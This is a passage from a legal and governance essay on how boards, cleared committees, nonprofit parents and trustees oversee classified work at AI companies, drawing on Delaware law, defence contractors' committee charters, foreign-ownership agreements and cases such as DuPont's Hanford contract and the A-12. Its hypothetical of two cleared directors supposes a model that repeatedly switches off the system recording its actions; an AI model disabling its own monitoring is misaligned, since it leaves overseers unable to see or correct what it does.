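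The agreements also purport to override outside directors' state-law duties. Those directors may instead serve the company only in ways they believe to be in the national interest. Verstein attributes this claim to the agreements themselves, and it is doubtful that a standard contract can displace state law when no statute mentions the arrangement. An American-owned AI company without such an agreement has even less basis for claiming an override, so its cleared directors probably keep all their Delaware duties, except where performing one would break a secrecy rule.

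Verstein also found that choosing directors for their trustworthiness can produce weak oversight. Companies often nominate retired admirals and generals because they expect the government to approve them, and then find them almost impossible to remove. One such director did not know how to use a laptop. These are anecdotes from mostly unnamed sources, and Verstein calls the findings tentative. But an AI company might easily make the same mistake by filling a classified-business committee with people who already hold clearances.

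Later scholars have mostly considered instead how company law could make boards serve national security. Slawotsky (2024) argues that directors could be liable under *Caremark* for failing to monitor risks to American national security. Parella and Reyes (2026), in *Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy*, propose treating supply-chain resilience as part of the duty to oversee. Neither proposal solves the problem of a board that security law keeps uninformed, though a court that accepted them might expect directors to pay closer attention to their company's government work.

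### Delegating to a committee and relying on it

Under Delaware law, the main way for a board to act when its directors can't all see the same information is to delegate to a committee. Section 141(c) of the state's corporation law lets a board give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of the board's powers. The full board must keep some, such as the power to change the bylaws, but it can delegate the power to stop a contract or withdraw a model. A board can therefore authorize directors with security clearances in advance to halt classified work without explaining their decision to anyone else.

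Section 141(e) protects the directors who are left out. They may rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and committees, and on experts whom the company selected with reasonable care, as long as they reasonably believe the matter is within the source's competence. An uncleared director can therefore accept a cleared committee's statement that it has reviewed a model's safety tests and found them satisfactory.

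This protection has limits because the board remains responsible for the whole company, and it would find it hard to rely reasonably on a committee whose members don't understand AI or never receive any test results. Without seeing anything classified, the uncleared directors can check the committee's membership, mandate and schedule, and ask whether it has a cleared technical adviser. It is unclear how much the committee must tell them. According to *Kalisman*, an ordinary special committee's duty to update the rest of the board "has not been fully determined", and secrecy rules make the question harder.

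### Public benefit corporations, charities and trustees

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. This lets directors turn down profitable secret work that they consider dangerous. The statute protects a balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. It doesn't define "informed" for a director who isn't allowed to see the relevant facts. A court would probably accept a decision based on everything the director could lawfully learn.

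Stockholders can sue to enforce the balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Members of the public can't sue over it, even if the charter names them as beneficiaries.

The directors of a charity that controls a company owe their duties to the charity's purpose, and the state attorney general can enforce those duties. The directors do not have to know about every project at the company, but they must use their control carefully and in good faith. This duty still applies if the charity has agreed to stay away from classified information. In that case, the directors would probably have to set limits on secret work, collect unclassified reports, and choose company directors who can obtain clearances. An attorney general who suspected neglect could investigate, but has no automatic right to classified records.

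A parent that limits its influence over a subsidiary may reduce its legal exposure. Verstein describes a case in which a foreign parent escaped liability for a contractor's wrongs because its foreign-ownership agreement showed how little influence it had. The claim in that case came from someone outside the company. A charity could not safely use the same defense against an attorney general, who might ask why it gave up its influence.

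Trustees who mainly elect directors are even further from the secret work, because they don't manage the company and don't have a director's right to information. The document that creates the trust sets their powers, and trust law requires them to use those powers in good faith and with care. If the trust holds shares, it can inspect certain records for a proper purpose, as other stockholders can. Under *Kalisman*, a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director when everyone understands that the director represents that stockholder. It's unclear whether this covers trustees who elect directors to serve the whole company, and it can't extend to classified material. The trustees' practical duty is probably to choose directors who will ask about secret work, and to replace those who don't.

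### Missing entries and missing evidence

Publicly traded companies must keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls, which give auditors and directors another way to notice unusual projects. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act exempts a person who cooperates with a federal agency on a national security matter from liability under these accounting rules if the agency's head issued a specific written directive under presidential authority. Each directive expires after a year unless renewed, and the agency must send Congress's intelligence committees an annual summary. In 2006 President George W. Bush authorized the Director of National Intelligence to issue these directives.

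A company could thus lawfully keep a secret project out of its ordinary accounts, and an audit committee might never find it. But the exception covers only the accounting rules. Its text does not excuse securities fraud or remove a director's duties under Delaware law. Investors may not learn of the project either, because a separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule keeps classified information out of public filings.

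The state secrets privilege can keep evidence of what went wrong out of court. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. Only the government can claim the privilege or waive it. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, and the judge must find a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The court then excludes the evidence. It may dismiss the whole suit if the plaintiffs cannot prove their case without the secrets, the defendants cannot defend themselves without them, or a trial would risk revealing them. The government can intervene in a suit between private parties to claim the privilege, so it could do so when stockholders sue directors.

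Many oversight suits would fail early because stockholders must present detailed facts when they sue. They usually get those facts by requesting the board's minutes. In 2025, Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and the materials that directors received. A company can't give stockholders minutes that are classified.

Missing records can hurt directors too. Weil (2021) notes that the court in the Boeing case thought it reasonable to infer that if helpful evidence was absent from the company's documents, it did not exist. A judge might not draw that inference when the law forbids the company to produce the documents, but directors would be unwise to rely on that. A cleared committee can protect itself by keeping an unclassified record of when it met, who attended, and whether it received a safety report, if security officials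 agree that these facts are not secret.

### Two directors and a dangerous model

Suppose officials have approved two directors on the seven-member board described earlier, instead of one, for access to the company's Pentagon SAP. Classified tests show that the company's custom model has repeatedly switched off the system that records its actions. The managers in charge want to deploy the model anyway.

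The two directors can discuss the test results only with each other and with others approved for the program. Even telling the other five directors "we have found a serious fault" could be a problem, because it might reveal that a military system has a weakness. The two should ask the program's security officials to approve an unclassified message, perhaps saying only that they recommend suspending the contract. They could also ask officials to approve another director or an independent expert for the program. These limits and options follow from existing secrecy rules, although officials could refuse both requests.

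Delaware law probably does not let the two directors do nothing, because they have seen the kind of warning that the *Caremark* cases forbid directors to ignore. They can question the managers, insist that they fix the problem, and raise it with the government officials who run the program. If those officials dismiss it, the directors can go to an inspector general whose staff have access to the program.

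They can order a halt to the deployment themselves if the board has already made them a committee with authority over classified work, although the company may then face a claim for breach of contract. Otherwise, they have only two of the seven votes. They could propose a general resolution giving a committee that authority, but at least two colleagues would have to support it without hearing the real reason.

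Section 141(e) would probably protect the other five directors if they followed the two directors' recommendation. They would be in a weaker position if they rejected it without asking more questions. They can't demand the test results, but they can ask the government to brief another director, or require an independent cleared review before deployment.

Years later, if the model caused a disaster, a court could examine whether the board had created a committee, what powers the committee had, how often it met, and how the other directors responded to its recommendation. The court probably could not examine the test results or what the two directors said about them in a secure room. Stockholders would therefore have a better chance suing a board that never set up oversight of classified work than suing two directors who read the warning and ignored it.

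## How defence contractors, universities and nonprofits govern secret work

Some defense contractors have a standing committee of directors with security clearances. Other organizations have arrangements for owners or trustees who are not allowed to see the secret work at all. AI companies could borrow from both, but most of these arrangements exist to control costs or protect secrets, and few address whether the work is safe.

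### Lockheed Martin and Boeing

Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026), which the board amended in October, requires the committee to have at least three directors with suitable clearances. All must be independent of management, and at least one must also sit on the audit committee. The chair is Heather Wilson, a former secretary of the Air Force. The other members are John Aquilino, a retired admiral, John Donovan, a former AT&T executive, and Patricia Yarrington, who was Chevron's chief financial officer. The full board elects the members and can remove them at any time.

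The committee reviews the strategy, operations and finances of the company's classified business and how managers handle its risks. It also reviews insider threats, the security of suppliers and the results of government security inspections. It has a separate duty to assess how AI, autonomy and other new technologies affect classified programs and customers' requirements. Members could fulfil that duty by asking only what the Pentagon will want to buy next, but the wording is broad enough for a director to ask how an AI system behaves.

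The committee must meet at least twice a year, partly without managers present. It can investigate anything within its remit and hire advisers at the company's expense, but advisers would need separate government approval to see classified material. The charter gives it no explicit power to stop a program.

The committee must report every action at the next board meeting, as far as classification allows. The full board can then revise most of those actions. For a compartmented project, the board can therefore overrule a decision that the committee may not be allowed to explain.

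Even the committee's members may not know about every program. Lockheed promises to request access to compartmented programs when the committee needs it for its duties, but members have no obligation to "routinely acquire and maintain continuous access". This limit makes sense because a large contractor may have many such programs, the Pentagon keeps the number of approved people to a minimum, and a director who knew about every program would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

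But the committee can ask for access only if it knows there is something to ask about. Someone already in a Pentagon special access program (SAP) must nominate each new person, so the committee would usually depend on managers to raise the subject, and a manager whose secret program is in trouble has a motive to delay doing so.

Boeing's *Special Programs Committee Charter* (2024) also calls for three or more cleared directors, but only two of them must be independent. The committee can operate with fewer than three if not enough willing directors hold clearances. Even Boeing, one of the world's largest defense contractors, evidently thought it might run short of cleared directors. An AI company with a small board and little history of government work would have more trouble finding them.

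Boeing's *Proxy Statement* for its 2026 annual meeting lists four members of the committee, all independent and all with engineering degrees. They are Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general and airline pilot; David Joyce, who ran GE's aviation business; John Richardson, a former head of the Navy; and Steven Mollenkopf, the former chief executive of Qualcomm, who also chairs Boeing's board. This is a stronger technical group than one would expect from Andrew Verstein's stories of retired officers who struggled with basic technology.

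Harris, Joyce and Richardson also sit on Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee, so most of the directors who review secret aircraft also spend a lot of time on aircraft safety. The overlap may just reflect who had the right experience. The safety committee hears about significant safety events at every meeting and lets safety officials speak to directors privately. Boeing's board had no safety committee before the 737 MAX crashes, according to the stockholders who sued it.

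The Special Programs Committee met three times in 2025, while the Aerospace Safety Committee met 16 times. Boeing reports that the Special Programs Committee reviewed classified programs' finances and operations, problems with suppliers, customers' expectations and security procedures. It also reviewed the programs' progress on safety and quality, although its charter does not list safety as one of the committee's duties. The charter therefore understates what the committee does, and other companies' charters may do the same.

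The committee also reviewed proposals and bids, so directors could object to a secret project before Boeing signed a contract. Boeing's documents contain no stronger evidence that directors consider whether the company should take on such projects. But the directors may have judged only the price and the chance of winning, and Boeing does not disclose whether they have ever opposed a bid.

After each meeting, the committee's chair reports to the full board on what the committee discussed and did. The charter requires any recommendations about risk to be consistent with protecting classified information. The chair could probably tell the board that an acknowledged program's costs are rising or that its safety review is late, but if the program is unacknowledged, the chair might be able to report little more than that the committee met.

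### SAIC, Leidos and Cubic

SAIC, which provides technology services to the government, used to have its Risk Oversight Committee oversee its classified business. SAIC's *Risk Oversight Committee Charter*, last updated in March 2024, gave the committee all of the board's powers over the subjects it covered, including classified business, as far as Delaware law allowed. This was a much broader grant of authority than Lockheed's or Boeing's. But the charter described the committee's role in classified business as general oversight and recommendations, so it was unclear whether the committee could cancel a contract.

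The charter did not require any member to hold a clearance. Its section on classified business covered policies and training only where they differed from those for ordinary business, although a separate section on risk let the committee review both without that limit. The narrower wording makes some sense, because a company does not need a second expense policy for secret work. But the same written safety process can work differently when most of the company's experts can't take part, and a director who looked only at differences in policy could miss that.

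SAIC dissolved the committee in March 2025. According to SAIC's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the committee had been spending increasing time on new technology, including AI, so the board created a Technology Committee to handle it. Oversight of the classified business moved to the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, which also selects directors, oversees ethics and compliance, and reviews transactions with related parties. That committee met four times to cover all of these duties in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The list of duties in its charter has one line on the classified business.

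One committee oversees SAIC's AI policies and another oversees its secret programs, so an AI system on a classified network falls under both. Katharina McFarland, a former Pentagon acquisition official who served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, has chaired both since April 2026 and can connect the two subjects. But Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency who joined the board in 2026, sits on the technology and audit committees, not the one that oversees classified business. SAIC lists seven members of the classified business committee, all independent, and does not mention a clearance requirement in its description of the committee.

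Leidos has no board committee for classified business, although 53% of its roughly 47,000 employees hold clearances. Leidos' *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes four standing committees, for audit and finance, pay, governance and ethics, and technology and information security. The technology committee oversees AI risks, but the description of its duties does not mention classified programs. Leidos still listed the same four committees after a new director joined in October 2026.

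Some Leidos directors may still watch the secret work. The board includes a former acting secretary of defense, a retired vice admiral who ran the Pentagon's information networks and a former Pentagon comptroller. The chair must hold a clearance under the Pentagon's rules, and the board can set up temporary committees. When more than half of a company's employees hold clearances, classified work is such a large part of the business that the full board may treat it as an ordinary subject. But without a charter, outsiders can't tell which director is responsible for it.

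Cubic makes military training systems and transit payment equipment. Its undated charter, *Classified Business Oversight Committee*, allows executives to make up as much as a third of the committee but requires the chair to be an independent director. Members hold clearances only where this is "necessary or desirable", and the charter acknowledges that the government may keep members out of compartmented programs.

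Unlike the other committees, Cubic's reviews classified programs with special operational or reputational risks, and managers report to it on particular projects that could harm the company's reputation. A director worried about the ethics of a secret project could raise it as a reputational risk, since most companies would expect a scandal if the project became public. But this is a poor substitute for a duty to consider ethics directly, because even a very harmful project poses little reputational risk if it is likely to stay secret forever.

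| Company | Board committee for classified business | Clearance requirement | Meetings | What reaches the full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Classified Business and Security Committee (4 members) | Yes | At least 2 a year | Every action, subject to classification |
| Boeing | Special Programs Committee (4 members) | Yes | 3 in 2025 | Topics and actions, reported by the chair |
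| SAIC | Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee (7 members) | None in the public description | 4 in fiscal 2026, on all subjects | Recommendations |
| Leidos | None | None | None | No separate reports |
| Cubic | Classified Business Oversight Committee | Where "necessary or desirable" | As often as the committee thinks necessary | Regular reports from the chair |

RTX, the parent of Raytheon, has had a Special Activities Committee for classified work. Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics, L3Harris and Palantir do not appear to have a separate committee for it, although the full board or another committee may cover the subject. If they don't have one, three of the nine contractors named here besides Cubic have a dedicated committee (Lockheed, Boeing and RTX), or four if SAIC's shared committee is counted. A committee of cleared directors is therefore an established option but not standard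 practice, and no security rule requires an American-owned company to have one.

### What the committees are for

These documents are good evidence that the committees exist, but not that they work. A charter lists what directors may or should do, and the minutes recording what they did are probably secret. Boeing's list of activities is more informative than a charter, but the company wrote it for its own shareholders. The Lockheed and Boeing committees must evaluate their own performance every year, but neither charter requires the company to publish the results. Lockheed has reported large losses on classified programs despite having such a committee, so directors with security clearances do not guarantee good results, even on the financial questions the charter stresses.

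Most of the listed duties concern cost, performance and security. Lockheed's charter specifically mentions problems on classified programs that create "material financial risk exposures". Neither Lockheed's charter nor Boeing's requires members to consider whether a secret project should exist, whether the customer might misuse the product, or whether the company has kept its public promises. Members could raise these questions under broad headings such as strategy or enterprise risk, but they could carry out every listed duty without doing so.

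A defence contractor could reasonably answer that deciding which weapons the country needs is the job of its customer, an elected government with its own lawyers, inspectors and budget committees. On this view, directors who refused a lawful weapon on ethical grounds would be using authority that nobody gave them. Many people find this argument persuasive for companies whose whole business is supplying the military.

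That argument is less persuasive for an AI company that told the public it would judge for itself whether its models were safe to use. Such a company could copy Lockheed's charter word for word and still have a committee that checks only budgets and security. It would need to add a duty to review safety and say what the committee can do when a review finds a problem.

### How foreign-ownership agreements work

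Contractors with foreign owners have the most detailed arrangements for keeping someone at the top of a company away from its secrets. Section 117.11 of the federal security rules applies when a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. Until the company deals with the problem to the government's satisfaction, it cannot get a facility clearance and may lose one it already has.

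The remedy depends on how much influence the foreign owner has. If the owner has too few votes to put anyone on the board, a board resolution denying it access is normally enough. If it has a minority stake with a right to a board seat, the company signs a security control agreement. If the owner effectively controls the company, a stricter arrangement is needed, either a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. A voting trust is similar to a proxy agreement, but the owner also transfers legal title to its shares to trustees.

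A special security agreement lets the foreign owner keep a say in how the business is run. The board has the two classes of director that Verstein described: uncleared inside directors, who represent the owner, and cleared outside directors. The outside directors must be American citizens who live in the United States and have had no earlier connection with the company or its owner. Under the Pentagon's usual terms, they must outnumber the inside directors. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of a large British defense company, operates under such an agreement.

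Giving a foreign owner that voice limits the company's access to secret information. A company with a special security agreement generally needs the government to find that its access would serve the national interest before it can receive the most sensitive information, including Top Secret material, SAPs and sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Congress has exempted some companies whose owners come from close allies such as Britain and Canada.

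Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to proxy holders, who must meet similar tests of citizenship, clearance and independence. The proxy holders sit on the board, where the owner has no representatives, and run the company almost as if they owned it. In return, the company faces no special limit on the classified information it can receive.

Both arrangements require a Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the outside directors or proxy holders, and any directors who are also cleared officers of the company. The committee makes sure the company has and follows rules for protecting classified information and export-controlled technology. The facility security officer advises it. The government meets with the committee every year to review how well the agreement is working, and the company must also submit an annual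 report.

Companies usually also have to control ordinary contact with the owner, so that secrets don't reach it through social meetings or shared servers. They keep records of visits, monitor calls and emails, and get approval before sharing services such as payroll or computer networks.

The two agreements leave the owner with different powers:

| Matter | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
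|---|---|---|
| Profits and the value of the shares | Owner keeps them | Owner keeps them |
| Seats on the board | Owner keeps a minority | Owner has none |
| Ordinary business strategy | Owner has a voice through its inside directors | Proxy holders decide |
| Sale of the company, merger, dissolution or bankruptcy | Owner keeps a say | The agreement can require the owner's consent |
| Handling of classified contracts | Cleared directors and officers decide | Proxy holders and cleared officers decide |
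| Access to classified information | None | None |

Suppose a company's foreign owner thinks a classified contract is losing too much money. Under a special security agreement, the board might have two inside directors, three outside directors and the chief executive. The inside directors can argue on the owner's behalf for tighter cost control across the company, using unclassified accounts, but the other four can outvote them. Under a proxy agreement, the owner has no director to argue its case, though it can complain about its returns and perhaps try to sell the company.

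The owner has even less room to act if it wants to end the contract because it thinks the work is dangerous. Pressure from the owner to abandon a classified contract is one of the harms the agreement is supposed to prevent, and the rules make no exception for good motives.

### Why an excluded nonprofit is in a different position

A nonprofit or trust that controls an AI company could be in much the same position as the foreign owner. It would have power over the company but no access to classified information, and would have to rely on others to look after its interests. A nonprofit would most resemble the foreign owner if it signed the broad version of the parent's exclusion text, which makes the subsidiary independent in performing classified contracts.

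Foreign-ownership agreements are meant to keep the owner from learning about or influencing secret work, so they don't provide the owner with safety reports or a procedure for objecting. For a nonprofit whose mission includes keeping AI safe, being shut out in this way would be a failure of oversight.

Outside directors and proxy holders are also poorly suited to this kind of oversight, because their job is to protect secrets from the owner. Nothing requires them to pass on the owner's concerns about how a product behaves. If an outside director thought a secret model was reckless, they could object inside the company but could not tell the owner why.

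The powers left to a foreign owner would not help a nonprofit much either. The right to approve a sale or merger protects an investment. If a nonprofit sold its AI company in protest at a secret project, it would get money for its charitable work, but the project would continue under a new owner. Dissolving the company might stop the project, but it would also end everything else the nonprofit wanted the company to do.

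A foreign owner is in one respect better off than an American nonprofit parent, because the government requires a company under foreign control to have independent, cleared board members and a committee that meets regularly. A company with an American nonprofit parent faces no such requirement. It can exclude the parent by resolution and leave the chief executive as the main source of information about classified work. An AI company would have to create such a committee voluntarily.

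The comparison between a voting trust and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is weaker still, despite the similar name. In a voting trust, cleared trustees take over the votes to keep the real owner out. Anthropic's trustees hold their power so that people with no financial stake can influence the company, and that role doesn't give them clearances. Voting trusts are a useful precedent in a narrower sense, because the government already accepts that someone independent of both a company and its owner can vote on the owner's behalf and see secret work. No security principle obviously prevents a similar person from having a duty to look after safety, although the government would have to agree to the terms.

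### The University of California's regents

The University of California is a better example of a nonprofit body overseeing secret work that most of its members can't see. It has run or helped run the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory since 1943. Today it is a partner in the separate companies that operate Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the other laboratory that designs nuclear warheads. It also runs the mostly unclassified Lawrence Berkeley laboratory directly.

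The university's governing board, the regents, passes resolutions that exclude most of its members from classified information. The resolutions name people individually, so the board has to renew them as its membership changes. The regents include a student and several state officials, among them the governor of California. Excluding such people is practical because getting security clearances for 26 members with short or political terms would take a lot of time and bring the laboratories little benefit.

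The exclusion formula states that an excluded person's position would not let them adversely affect classified contracts. Federal officials have accepted the exclusions in these resolutions, even though the regents as a group can affect such contracts. In 2005 the regents voted on whether to compete for the Los Alamos contract, and a vote against competing would have ended more than sixty years of university management. The officials' acceptance supports the lenient reading of the formula, in which they look only at each member's individual authority.

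The regents also didn't need access to secrets to decide the 2005 vote. They could weigh the university's reputation, the effect on its scientists, the money and the morality of designing nuclear weapons without seeing any designs. Students and faculty had argued about the same question in public for decades. An AI company's nonprofit parent could likewise decide openly whether the company should do military work at all, and on what general conditions.

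Checking the work itself is harder. The regents can receive unclassified reports, including the government's annual ratings of the laboratories' performance, and the university helps choose board members for the operating companies. An excluded regent relies on the university's representatives, who rely on the laboratory's managers, and classification can limit the information shared at each step.

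The safety of the weapons does not depend on that chain. Federal law requires the directors of the weapons laboratories to assess the safety, reliability and performance of the country's nuclear weapons every year, with help from teams of experts who challenge the findings. The secretaries of defense and energy must send the directors' reports to the president unchanged, and the president must forward them to Congress. This gives the technical experts a protected way to report bad news to people with the clearance and authority to act on it. The regents don't need to know much about the weapons partly because Congress created this system, but no comparable law covers classified AI models.

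### RAND, MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory

Several nonprofits do secret research as their main business. RAND and MITRE each have a board of trustees and run research centers that the government funds for long-term work. Johns Hopkins University owns the Applied Physics Laboratory through a separate company with its own board of managers. The laboratory develops military and space technology, and this structure lets people with relevant experience supervise it while the university's main board and most of its academic departments stay away from the secret work.

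The boards of these organizations usually include former military, intelligence or defence officials, who can get security clearances more easily than most trustees. This helps the board get access to secret work, but former officials may share the government customer's assumptions about what is worth doing. Nonprofit status removes pressure from shareholders for higher profits, but it does not correct for this, because a research nonprofit can still depend on a few government agencies for most of its income.

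Federal rules require government-funded research centers, such as those at RAND and MITRE, to work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid conflicts of interest, and fully disclose their affairs to the agency that sponsors them. The agency reviews the arrangement at least every five years before renewing it. These rules subject the centers to real scrutiny by outsiders who are allowed to see the work. But the sponsoring agency is also the main customer, so it is unlikely to object to a reckless product that it wants.

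Secret work also rarely conflicts with these nonprofits' missions, as people worry it could at AI companies. RAND, MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory do secret work largely because helping the government with difficult problems is part of their mission, so a trustee who approves a classified project is usually serving the organization's purpose. A nonprofit that controls an AI company may have promised to protect the public from the technology the government wants to use. Its trustees could have a duty to oppose a project even if it is lawful, well run and meets the government's requirements.

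## Cases in which secrecy cut out a company's own overseers

Charters and regulations set out what overseers should be able to learn about secret work. Half a dozen episodes since 1942 show what some overseers actually learned, and what they could still do when they learned too little. The evidence is skewed towards failures, which become public far more often than successes. A huge cost overrun reaches Congress, but if a cleared director talked a company out of a reckless program, nobody outside the program would have heard about it. Some of the best-known stories also rest on a memoir or on unnamed sources. The cases can therefore show how secrecy defeats oversight, but they can't show how often it does.

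### DuPont and the face-down papers

In late 1942 Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate a plant for making plutonium. Nobody had yet produced more than a speck of it. Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025) excerpts Groves's memoir, which describes the board meeting that approved the work. Papers lay face down on the table in front of the directors, who were asked not to look at them. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, explained that the executive committee recommended a government contract in an unexplored field. He said the project would strain the company to the utmost and might, under some conditions, nearly destroy it. Its purpose was secret, but any director could read the papers before voting. According to Groves, all of them voted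 in favor and nobody turned the papers over, then or afterwards.

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Carpenter could not remember the papers and suspected Groves of being a little dramatic. But he confirmed that about nine members of the executive committee knew what the project was, and that the board of thirty ratified their decision without discussing it further. He also recalled that all the directors had clearances and could have asked about anything, though he said somebody should check some of this. There is some reason to doubt the clearances, because Groves wrote that he had no time for detailed security checks before negotiating with companies and relied on their discretion instead.

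The directors kept all their formal power. They knew who the customer was, how large the job was and that it might ruin the company. Most of a board would know much less about an unacknowledged program today. The directors apparently could have learned the rest by turning over a sheet of paper. DuPont is therefore better evidence that directors defer to officers than that secrecy shuts directors out. Carpenter thought such deference was normal, since the decisions of such a large board are "apt to be rather perfunctory" when its members trust the company's officers.

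The few people who did know the details had good technical advice. One member of the executive committee, Charles Stine, was a scientist, and several of the company's engineers joined an expert committee that visited the three laboratories competing to make bomb material. An AI company that told only its chief executive and general counsel about a secret project would be restricting knowledge as DuPont did, but without the advice of its own engineers.

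DuPont agreed to a profit of one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. The government accepted responsibility for any damage. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025) quotes Groves's explanation that the need to maintain security made ordinary insurance impossible. The plant, at Hanford in Washington State, made the plutonium for the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

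The government's promise protected shareholders but no one else. Carpenter remembered about 50,000 people on and around the site, and plans to evacuate towns up to about 100 miles away if the nuclear reaction got out of control. A director who worried about the neighbors, and not only the company, would have needed to read the papers. Decades of plutonium production, most of it after DuPont left, eventually made Hanford one of the most contaminated places in the country.

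The outcome may make the board's trust look wiser than it was. The directors voted during a world war, on a project that the government feared Germany was also pursuing. A company with an ordinary peacetime contract would have a weaker excuse for not asking questions. The record is also thin, consisting mainly of the memories of two men who both had reason to be proud of the decision.

### The A-12 and the analysts who arrived late

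The A-12, a stealth bomber meant for the Navy's aircraft carriers, was a special access program (SAP) from the beginning. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the development contract in January 1988 and had to cover any costs above a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused to bail them out, and the Navy cancelled the contract three years later. GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991) reports that by then the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion, while the contractors expected $5.4 billion. The first flight had slipped from June 1990 to September 1992.

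In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026) describes a Pentagon office that routinely analyzed contractors' data and warned senior officials when a program was likely to cost more than planned. The office, where Abba worked at the time, could not do this for the A-12 because the program was so highly classified. Its staff did not work for the two companies, but their job was much like a safety team's because they independently checked the claims of people who wanted a project to continue.

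On March 26, 1990, during a review of four military aircraft, a senior official arranged for Gary Christle's office to see cost data on the A-12. One analyst looked at the data and told Christle that the contract was a disaster. Christle then checked the data himself and reported that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. This took a day or two, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). Christle found the trouble easy to see when he compared the contractors' monthly cost reports with the records of earlier aircraft at the same stage, which required access to the reports but no understanding of stealth technology.

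People with access had already spotted trouble, so secrecy was not to blame for everything that went wrong. In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst calculated that the contract might run $200 million over its ceiling. The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, gave his superiors a lower estimate. That October the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun, but withdrew the warning after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

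Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes of the failure, along with protective Navy officials, a bureaucracy reluctant to challenge its superiors, and overly optimistic contractors. Staff abandoned the standard reporting procedures and passed information by word of mouth, which would have made it harder to notice later that the story had changed. In May 1990, after the contractors admitted that they would probably exceed the ceiling, Rear Admiral John Calvert told Elberfeld not to bring a paper on the problem to a meeting with the Navy's top acquisition official. Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly.

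Secrecy also weakened Christle's influence after he got access. Betti thought him very knowledgeable but considered him a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, and preferred the assurances of the Navy and the contractors. On April 13 Betti telephoned the two companies. General Dynamics conceded a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, and McDonnell Douglas denied there would be any overrun. Cheney told Congress on April 26 that the aircraft was on course. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more for about $1.2 billion, and the next day the contractors announced that they were late, over the ceiling and unable to meet some of the specifications.

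The rules had kept Christle away from the program, and officials then discounted his warning because he was new to it. A safety researcher who gains access to a secret AI project a week before deployment could easily be discounted for the same reason.

The inspector general also reported that when Pentagon cost estimators visited General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth in January 1990, security rules required them to leave their notes with the company for review. One set disappeared, and the company then concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The procedure seems to have complied with the regulations, but the inspector general objected to any arrangement that gives a contractor control over its overseers' work. An AI company would create a similar weakness if the managers of a secret project kept the safety team's notes.

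Little is known about what the two companies' boards knew. During the April 13 call, the chief executive of General Dynamics said that the company had started an independent "Red Team" assessment of the program, which suggests some doubt at headquarters about program managers' reports. The two companies gave shareholders contradictory accounts. They had agreed to split profits and losses about equally, yet for the quarter that ended in June 1990 General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas reported none. McDonnell Douglas was counting on claims against the government that it had not yet submitted, and on cost cuts that the inspector general called vague and unsupported.

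Betti resigned, and the Navy forced one admiral to retire and reassigned two other officers. In the lawsuit over the cancellation, the contractors argued that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth it had already gained from other secret programs. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that neither side could collect from the other, because state secrets prevented any court from judging this defense. The two sides settled in 2014.

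The A-12 is the best documented of these cases. Investigators interviewed witnesses under oath, and auditors checked the accounts. The main reports give the same dates and figures but differ on who was at fault. Beach's team thought Betti had acted appropriately, while the inspector general thought Betti should have made the Navy show what was wrong with Christle's numbers. Abba admired both Betti and Christle, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account matches the audit on nearly every important point. Beach also recommended fixing any gaps in oversight that security requirements had caused.

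### Qwest and the executive who said he knew more

An executive with secret information can also cite it to justify decisions that colleagues cannot check. Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, sold $52 million of its stock in April and May 2001. Qwest was then telling investors to expect revenue of at least $21.3 billion for the year. Its finance staff had warned Nacchio that reaching that figure depended on one-time sales of network capacity, and that the market for those sales was shrinking. Qwest cut its forecast by $1 billion in September. In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio on 19 counts of insider trading.

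Nacchio argued in his defense that he was optimistic for good reasons that the finance staff did not know about. His lawyers said in court filings that he expected secret government contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars (Burnett and Smith 2007, *Documents*). He also believed that Qwest was in line to build a $2 billion private network for the government. One important meeting with an official took place at the ranch of Qwest's founder, Philip Anschutz. Robin Szeliga, a senior finance executive who became chief financial officer, could not attend, presumably because she had no clearance.

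If this is true, the people who prepared Qwest's forecasts could not include contracts that their chief executive was counting on, or tell him that he was too hopeful about them. They could still produce their own estimates and argue for telling investors more. The company's controller did argue for this, but Nacchio had the final say over public disclosures.

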